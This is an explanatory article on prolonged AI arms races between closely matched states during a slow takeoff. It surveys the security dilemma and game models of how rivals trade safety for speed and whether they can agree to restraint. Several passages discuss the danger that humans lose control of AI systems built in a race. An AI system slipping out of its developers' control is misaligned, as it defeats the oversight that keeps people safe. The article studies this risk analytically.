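# Prolonged arms racing between closely matched AI powers in a slow takeoff

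## The scenario, the terms it needs and the views about it

Prolonged arms racing between AI powers is a scenario in which two or three states improve their AI at nearly the same pace for years and none gets far enough ahead to win. For example, the United States might be six months ahead of China, with a third power a year behind both. The United States uses its newest system for cyber operations, logistics and weapons design. Before it can gain a lasting advantage, China has built, bought or stolen an equivalent, and the same happens with each later system. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither can safely use a temporary lead to defeat the other. The race continues because no government can win it and none trusts the others enough to stop. As of October 2026 this is still a forecast, and people who study it disagree about whether it would be worse than a short race.

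Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff, also called gradual or soft, lasts years, which gives rivals time to see it, react and copy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes a soft takeoff as one in which many sectors of society adjust together to small steps in AI, whereas in a harder takeoff a single project gets far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. A takeoff at that pace would still count as slow, even though most defence ministries could not adapt quickly enough to keep up.

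Near-peers are rival powers close enough in AI and military strength that none can expect to defeat the others without unacceptable losses. A power has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to overpower all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the advantage had to be enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country can be well ahead of its opponents and still have no way to win without unacceptable losses. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. Those were limited wars, so they are weak evidence of what a country would do if it thought its survival was at stake.

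In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military strength unusually fast, each in response to the other. Two countries that invest heavily in AI because their companies want customers are competing, but they are in an arms race only if the investment builds military strength and each is responding to the other. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, make this distinction harder to draw because the same model can write advertising copy and look for security flaws in a foreign network.

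### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the standard explanation for why states end up in such a race even when all of them would prefer not to. What one state does to protect itself makes another less secure, so the other responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours. By contrast, Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

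Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but that was better than letting Russia build alone, so the author recommended building. The author never considered the case in which neither built.

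In Jervis's account, the dilemma depends most on how badly a state suffers if it holds back and the other does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People in the AI debate disagree in the same way. If takeoff is slow and a few months' lag is survivable, the loser of each round suffers less, and there should be less panic. This counts in favour of a slow takeoff, but only as long as leaders believe that they can catch up.

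Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with defending. Jervis asks two questions about this balance. The first is whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether a state does better to strike first with its existing forces, which mostly affects crises. Where defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival answers with one smaller still, and the process dies out. For example, if every answer is half the size of the move before it, an initial 100 units of new arms leads to 200 units in total. If every answer is larger than the last move, the process has no natural limit.

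The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fixed fortress, for example, is recognisably defensive because it cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Where states can protect themselves with such defences, peaceful states can recognise one another, everyone gets some warning when a rival starts buying offensive weapons, and a treaty can specify which weapons it bans. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four worlds.

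| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure enough. Most periods of history fit here. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get warning. | Doubly stable. |

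Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. Jervis's signs of a defensive weapon are that it cannot move, has a short range or works only on home soil. Software has none of these physical limits. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve cyber defence but is also a potent tool for breaking it. They add that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of a system's capabilities are often inaccurate. Jervis also says that weapons relying on surprise are almost always offensive, and this does apply to software. A hidden intrusion into a rival's command network is hard to explain as self-protection if the rival finds it.

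It is less clear whether AI would favour offence or defence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, track down the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts even if a superintelligence were making them. Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, since an attacker gains nothing if the victim can still retaliate. As long as the missiles stay hidden, AI rivals are in the top right-hand cell of the table, where states arm against one another but can usually tolerate it. If attackers can use AI to find the missiles, the rivals move to the top left-hand cell, where offence has the advantage.

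They could also move there by mistake. Jervis writes that in 1914 governments believed attack had the advantage and rushed to strike first, then found that trenches and machine guns favoured defence. A false belief that AI had made retaliation impossible could cause the same rush in a crisis, a risk that Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the right-hand column, a state can have difficulty showing that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage every state adopts defensive forces, whether or not it is peaceful, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its intentions.

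### The worry as a chain

The case for fearing a long, even contest consists of five claims, each of which leads to the next.

1. Rivals stay close. Copying, espionage and trade keep the gap to months, and nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Closeness causes safety erosion: developers and governments cut tests, safeguards or delays in order to keep up with a competitor.
3. Rivalry pushes AI into military use before the systems are reliable enough for it.
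4. Crises become frequent and dangerous. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a raised chance of war and little time to decide, and unreliable, fast-acting systems worsen both conditions.
5. The rivals cannot reach a settlement, an agreement that limits the competition and that both sides expect to last, because they lack verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps its word.

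Any of these can fail while the others hold. One side might run out of chips or money and fall behind. Close competitors might keep up their testing, because a system that misbehaves is useless to its owner too. Generals are often reluctant to depend on equipment they cannot predict, and could remain so even in a tense decade. Crises might stay rare if nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, or if AI helps them see what the other side is doing. And two governments might find that they can verify enough for an agreement, or that a partial agreement is worth having without full verification.

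A chain of five uncertain claims is much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17 per cent chance of being true. This figure is only an illustration, and it matters less than it seems to because much of the harm does not require all five. Safety erosion at a frontier developer could cause a disaster without military involvement. A single crisis could lead to war even if crises were rare.

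### Where the idea comes from

The earliest writing on AI races was about a much shorter event than a slow takeoff. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considers software that matches skilled humans and then designs its own successors, too quickly for people to deliberate about the process or supervise it. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, as it had sometimes defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation. Shulman examines how far the nuclear comparison holds.

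Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave three reasons for thinking that a race to such an intelligence explosion would differ from the race for the bomb. First, a small lead could turn into a huge military gap, because a rival a few months behind might be many generations behind in technology. Second, development itself could cause a catastrophe. Everyone would share the danger but only the winner would get the prize, so each competitor would have a reason to trade safety for speed. Third, an agreement would be harder to check, because AI research needs skilled people and computers rather than the rare materials and large, recognisable plants that a bomb programme needs. Checking would therefore require very intrusive monitoring, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish.

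Only the first of these reasons depends on speed. Without an intelligence explosion, the reasons to cut corners and the obstacles to inspection remain, but nobody wins. In a passage on drones, Shulman and Armstrong say that a state that lags slightly can use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter a rival with better machines. They meant this as a reason not to worry much about ordinary military AI, but it also fairly closely describes the position of closely matched powers in a slow takeoff.

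In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly linked the number of leading projects to the speed of takeoff. He argued that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in front, while one lasting many years could leave several close together throughout, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. His chapter on multipolar scenarios mostly covers the economy of a world with many superintelligent agents, including wages and populations of copied minds, and whether that world would later come under a single power. It gives less attention to the years of rivalry beforehand.

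Mateusz comes closer to them. In one branch of his argument, the United States starts a national project to win a decisive advantage and China responds with its own. Both make steady, mostly symmetric progress, but neither gains that advantage or dares to strike first. The result resembles the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of power and perhaps an AI system in charge of a country's nuclear weapons. He presents this as one possible outcome and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

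In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues named three dangers of a race to AI far more capable than people. The first is that a country may lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, where most of the talk about racing comes from.

War is the second danger, and the paper describes several ways it could start. Automated warfare would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Rivals who cannot measure each other's AI might each conclude that they would win. A government that saw the balance of power shifting against it might attack while it still could, as governments have done before. The paper gives reasons to doubt this last possibility: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the rival's programme, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres is hard to imagine. Even so, the paper argues that a government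 might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly pulling ahead of everyone else's.

The third danger, absent from past arms races, is that humans lose control of the AI. Racing leaves less time for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It also encourages secrecy and lets the least careful competitor determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues favour fairly modest remedies. They want countries to work together on safety and give away what they learn, much as the United States shared with the Soviet Union the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

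A slow takeoff would change the weight of the three dangers. Losing a round matters less when another follows. States should also have less fear of a sudden shift in power, but if they cannot measure each other's strength, they have many more years in which to misjudge it. The effect on control is hardest to predict, because a long contest gives researchers more time but also gives competitors more occasions to ignore their advice. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and international relations, examines whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before human-level AI or in the rapid race itself. Sarah Kreps argues in her contribution that speeding up development could make relations between states more stable. If she is right, the long period of uncertainty is more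 dangerous than the rapid race.

### Views against the worry

Many people who expect a slow takeoff find it reassuring. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting one in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a very powerful one that is already changing the world. Most of the essay is about whether takeoff will be slow, but an argument about safety follows from it. If weak systems come first, their failures will be survivable, people will have time to fix the causes, and governments will see what is coming. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the converse point that very fast change leaves no time for long deliberation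 or for trial and error. The argument seems right about what a slow takeoff makes possible. But rivals may not use the time this way, because a developer six months ahead can spend those months on testing or on the next model. The second claim in the chain is a prediction about which it will choose.

Another group of critics denies that parity would last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, stated this view in the title of a 2019 essay, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". Shulman and Armstrong's point about months and generations does not strictly need an explosion, because if progress speeds up while the gap in time stays the same, the gap in technology grows. Some advocates of racing rely on a lead of this sort. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies gaining "robust military superiority", and the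 former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the same year that the United States could spend part of a healthy lead on safety. Other analysts reply that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Spying on the Manhattan Project, for example, helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb by 1949. Anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's view should expect the chain to break at its first link, but the outcome could still be bad. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a national monopoly on such technology could become permanent, possibly in the form of lasting totalitarianism.

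Finally, some people say that no arms race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". (The defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to the term on separate, military grounds.) A fair amount of evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, and the journalist Garrison Lovely found that its report cited no evidence that China was aiming at the same thing. Neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear race. The US government has also let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country in an arms race would be unlikely to do.

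Public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government is planning, though. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also specifically about a sprint to superintelligence, and two states could arm against each other with ordinary military AI for years without either making that sprint. Rendall and colleagues agree with him that China does not appear to be racing, but they worry that it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it already has.

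## Game models of safety in a race

The claim that close rivals cut back on safety comes mostly from game theory. A game model reduces a race to a few competitors, their possible choices and the value each puts on every outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Much of the work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

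### A race with one finish line

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

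Two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can accept defeat, which has an expected value of s(1 − e), because it gets 1 − e if the leader's AI works and nothing if it doesn't. Or it can overtake and win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which has an expected value of about s − D. Overtaking is better when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

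With enmity e = 1, a lead of 0.5 lets the leader choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance. Less hostile rivals do better, but not by much if they are close. With e = 0.4, a lead of 0.1 still gives a 75 per cent chance of disaster. In an exact tie, disaster is certain unless enmity is zero.

Full precautions reduce a team's capability by one unit in this model, so D is the lead as a share of the capability given up for full safety. If a developer would need a year to do everything its safety staff want, and its most hostile rival is five weeks behind, it has time for about a tenth of that work before the rival catches up. Near-peers have small leads by definition, which is why people cite this model as a reason to fear parity. The teams in the model are neither reckless nor misinformed. Armstrong and colleagues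 suggest that if the race takes some time, the teams reach this low level of safety in steps, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the other.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than corner-cutting. When μ is no larger than e and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average chance of disaster among n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's average lead over the second-best team, which is μ/(n + 1).

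The model's most surprising result is about information. The percentages below follow from its formulas.

| Average chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

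Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, or ties for it, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot find out that the race is close. Which of the other two conditions is worse depends on enmity and μ. When teams know only their own capability, those with low capability take the risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team happens to be weak. Adding teams can then make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to just over 1 per cent with five.

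*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in the version of the game with public capabilities. For two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, the expected payoff is one sixth. It would be one half if both took full precautions. Competing on safety therefore leaves both teams worse off, but neither would gain by stopping alone.

These results depend on how much capability a team loses by taking precautions. Suppose full safety reduces capability by only a tenth of a unit. The trailing team then has to give up ten times as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can use its lead to maintain ten times as much safety as before. A lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety even at maximum enmity. Armstrong and colleagues make much the same point using μ, and recommend steering research towards kinds of AI in which skipping precautions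 gains little.

### Luck, and what rivals know

Disaster is certain in a tie because of another assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the certain win with a probability of winning. A number called decisiveness, m, sets how much a small edge improves a state's chances. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches the original one.

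Their formula makes a tie much less dangerous. Suppose two states know they are equally matched and choose the same safety level s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the gain is mxse/4. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by x/2 through extra disasters, because the state wins half the time. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). With e = 1 and m = 4, where an edge of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, both states choose s = 0.5. With m = 20, where the same edge gives an 88 per cent chance, they choose s = 0.1.

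Parity is most dangerous when a race is highly decisive, meaning that small advantages reliably determine who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. They expect low decisiveness when developers must search widely for an idea that works. Successive frontier models look more like iteration, at least while developers improve them mainly with known methods and more computing power. A change of method would make the outcome depend more on luck and, by this reasoning, make the race somewhat safer.

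Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the exception as a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The benefit of disclosure comes from states that find they are far apart, so it does not extend to near-peers, which cut safety when they learn how close they are.

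Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety becomes a public good that each state leaves partly to the other. In a slow takeoff the runner-up will usually be running powerful systems too, so this version is probably more relevant.

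### When the trailing state is the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the trailing team never deploys anything and matters only because it might. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets either of two states deploy at any time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology to try to win. Its newest version is the most powerful but the most likely to cause a disaster, while an older version is weaker and better understood. At level 3, the technology is completely safe. The race ends at the first success or disaster.

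They compare a tie, with both states at level 2, to a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. In one of their examples, an attempt with a state's newest version carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and an attempt with a version one step behind carries 1 per cent. A state at level 1 that wants to compete has only its newest version, so it must take the 11 per cent risk. Once it reaches level 2, it can use an equally capable version, now one step behind its newest, at a 1 per cent risk. Catching up therefore makes the race safer, provided that the trailing state would otherwise have taken the larger risk.

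A trailing state deploys unsafe technology when it strongly wants to avoid losing and its inferior version has a decent chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the opposite result when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance of winning. The trailing state then waits to deploy, and catching up raises the danger because it leads both states to deploy. If enmity and the chance of winning are low enough, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

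*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support, since participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

Near-parity may still be dangerous when hostility is high, because Stafford and colleagues count two sides as tied only if they understand the technology equally well. A country that stays six months behind for years, with good engineers and a strong fear of losing, is more like the capable laggard in their model than like an equal. Near-peers could move between these two conditions several times during a slow takeoff. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify helping one side catch up or pull away. They think reducing enmity would often be better, because in their model more enmity never lowers the risk.

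If safety research makes the newest version safer, a state may deploy it when it would otherwise have waited or used an older one. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their newest version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, an equilibrium exists in which neither deploys while one is ahead, and both use the older version if they tie. Research that reduces the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A large enough improvement avoids this problem, because once states use their newest version in every situation, they cannot respond to further safety gains by deploying it more often. One of the main attractions of a slow takeoff is that it allows more years for safety research, but bolder deployment could offset some of the benefit.

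### Races of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines the length of the race directly. The race has W steps, with an income b to share at each step and a large prize B at the end. A careful developer pays a small cost at every step and works at speed 1. A careless one skips the cost and works at a higher speed, v, but faces a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Conditional developers start careful, then copy their rival's previous move. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to imitate those who are doing better, and see which behaviour spreads. They don't assume that anyone calculates an equilibrium.

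The important comparison is between the prize divided by the number of steps and the income at each step. In the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per step. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step and the income matters little. Over a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so almost all of the developers' earnings come from income.

In a short race, careless developers finish v times sooner than careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Two careful developers share the prize, as do two careless ones. Both would do better by being careful together if p is above 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carefulness spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between them,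 everyone would gain from shared caution, but carelessness takes over anyway. More competitors widen this range, because a single careless developer can beat any number of careful ones.

In a long race the result can reverse. A careless developer earns slightly more until a conditional rival copies its carelessness, and it still risks losing everything it has earned. Han and colleagues find that when the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, careless developers dominate short races, while careful and conditional developers dominate long ones. This is the best support from a game model for the view that a long race is safer than a short one.

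How much it supports that view depends on what "long" means. Han and colleagues measure a race's length by the value of the prize per step, not by calendar time. A ten-year takeoff could still be a short race in their sense if whoever led at the end gained lasting military dominance. It would be a long race if each new model earned a great deal and none brought dominance. So which kind of race near-peers are in depends on whether they believe there is a final prize, and a government can come to believe this quite suddenly.

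Applying the model to states raises other difficulties. Imitation makes sense for firms that can watch many rivals succeed and fail, but the United States and China have few earlier superpower races to learn from. In the main version, a setback harms only the careless developer. When Han and colleagues let it harm competitors too, developers in long races became more willing to take risks. They also recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races, but they measure welfare as the average benefit to developers, which leaves out the harm an accident would do to anyone else.

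### Races with no finish line

Closely matched powers might never reach a final prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that can go on indefinitely. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

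In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate h while either firm is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. If h is smaller than that difference, both firms prefer racing despite the danger, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them at the threshold permanently. If h is larger, both prefer to keep pace.

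That doesn't mean they will. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless, slowing down for a while avoids the danger, but the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets no matching restraint from the rival. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if h exceeds (1 − g)α, the larger limit. Between the two limits, mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At h = 0.7, the firms hold back if each expects the other to, and race if each expects a race.

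This differs sharply from *Racing to the Precipice*, where equality was the worst case. Here two equal firms can hold back indefinitely. A firm that stops holding back gains only a lead, not outright victory. Its rival can then speed up as well, and both face the danger from then on. An unequal race may be worse. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause to let its rival catch up, after which both hold back. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

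Fudenberg and Koh have profit-making firms in mind, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. States care more about relative position, which in the model means a β close to α. As β approaches α, the lower limit falls to zero and the upper limit doesn't change. The rivals then gain almost nothing by racing together, so even a small danger makes both prefer restraint, but a race can still sustain itself over a wide range of risk. The British officer was in a similar position in 1903 when he recommended the Persian railway in case Russia built one.

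Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and when its rival can see it. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead equal to three months of top-speed work before its rival can respond, and the rival cannot win it back by racing. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. At high levels, they hold back however long the delay is, because the danger alone deters them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

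Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, thought that knowing more about rivals could be harmful. The two results are compatible because the rivals learn different things. In a single contest, they learn where they stand before making their only choice, and take more risk if they find they are close, whereas in an endless contest they learn what the other is doing while they can still respond. Near-peers in a slow takeoff would learn both. They already know roughly that they are close, so the information they lack is mostly the useful kind, about what the other is doing.

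Faster safety research (a higher g) favours restraint in the model but doesn't guarantee it. In a version where risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can sustain itself even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while human time restricts how much of the output people can check. If safety research depends on that checking, g would fall relative to the top speed of development as AI improved. Both limits would then rise, and levels of risk that once held the firms back would no longer do so.

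### How much weight the models can bear

The models are most useful for identifying the assumptions that make a close race dangerous: safety must slow development a lot, finishing first must bring a large and lasting gain, and a small advantage must be enough to decide who finishes first. If rivals can also hide what they are doing, restraint is harder to sustain even without a final prize. When several of these conditions fail, a close race can be fairly harmless, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model equality even helps. Whether each condition holds is a factual question about AI. For example, whether testing delays a release by a week or a year matters more to the result than any refinement of the mathematics. How companies have treated their own safety rules under pressure is more direct evidence than a model's equilibrium.

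These models can't establish how likely a disaster is, because their risk figures depend on numbers the modellers chose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, studies whether a front-runner and a laggard would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It gives a pause a safety level of 1 and racing a safety level of 0.85, so its 15 per cent risk of catastrophe is an assumption. The 90 per cent figure in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from choosing a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, or the decisiveness of AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate the size of the forces behind racing. It calibrates a takeoff period and separates the effects of impatience, of danger that falls on others and of the contest itself, but these estimates can only be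 as accurate as the calibration.

Many of the models also simplify who is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) assumes two identical players with a fixed, shared rate of safety learning, though it acknowledges as a limitation that private companies and smaller states may be players too. This matters for a contest between countries because the companies within each country also compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. An American company with a six-month lead over China but a two-week lead over its nearest American rival may have only two weeks for safety work. Its safety level could stay low even if China fell far behind.

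## Game models of arming and agreement

The models so far concern how carefully rivals develop AI. Governments also decide whether to compete at all, and two of them may keep building up military AI for years even though each would be better off if both stopped. Each may want restraint but doubt that the other will show it, or each may want to take advantage of the other's restraint. These two problems call for different remedies.

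The table gives one country's score for a round of competition, such as one generation of military AI. Its rival faces the same scores.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In a trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to do the same, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it prefers to race, because it gets 2 instead of 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. Two peaceful countries that are each 60 per cent sure the other will hold back will race, but they would both hold back if each were slightly more than two-thirds sure.

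In a prisoner's dilemma, if a rival will hold back with probability p, racing has an expected score of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p expected from holding back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country that fully trusts its rival still scores 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. In a single round, both countries race and score 2 each, though each would score 4 if both held back.

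### How much a near-peer gains by racing alone

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, a race makes both war and loss of control over the AI more likely, and even a controlled system could give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. A government that understood this would not build superintelligence if it trusted its rivals not to.

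In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. By the same calculation as before, holding back is the better choice if the rival does so with a probability above 1/9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. Without enough confidence that its rival will hold back, though, even a government that fears losing control of superintelligence races. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build.

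This argument applies less well to rivals who cannot win. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual improvement would probably leave other states near parity. A state that raced while its rival held back would then be less likely to provoke an attack or cause a catastrophe, and it could still gain better drones or cyber weapons. A slow takeoff lowers the stakes, but it could also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma by making racing less frightening.

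James Fearon thinks a near-peer would gain little by racing. In his essay for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match, because the weaker side can still raise the risk of nuclear war if it cares enough about the outcome. This would still be true if AI made one country far richer than another.

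To escape this situation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon points out that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody can test. The defender could add decoys, move missile submarines to inland lakes or hide small bombs in the attacker's country in advance. AI might still help an army take territory that the defender considers less than vital. Even there, Fearon guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, which exposes them.

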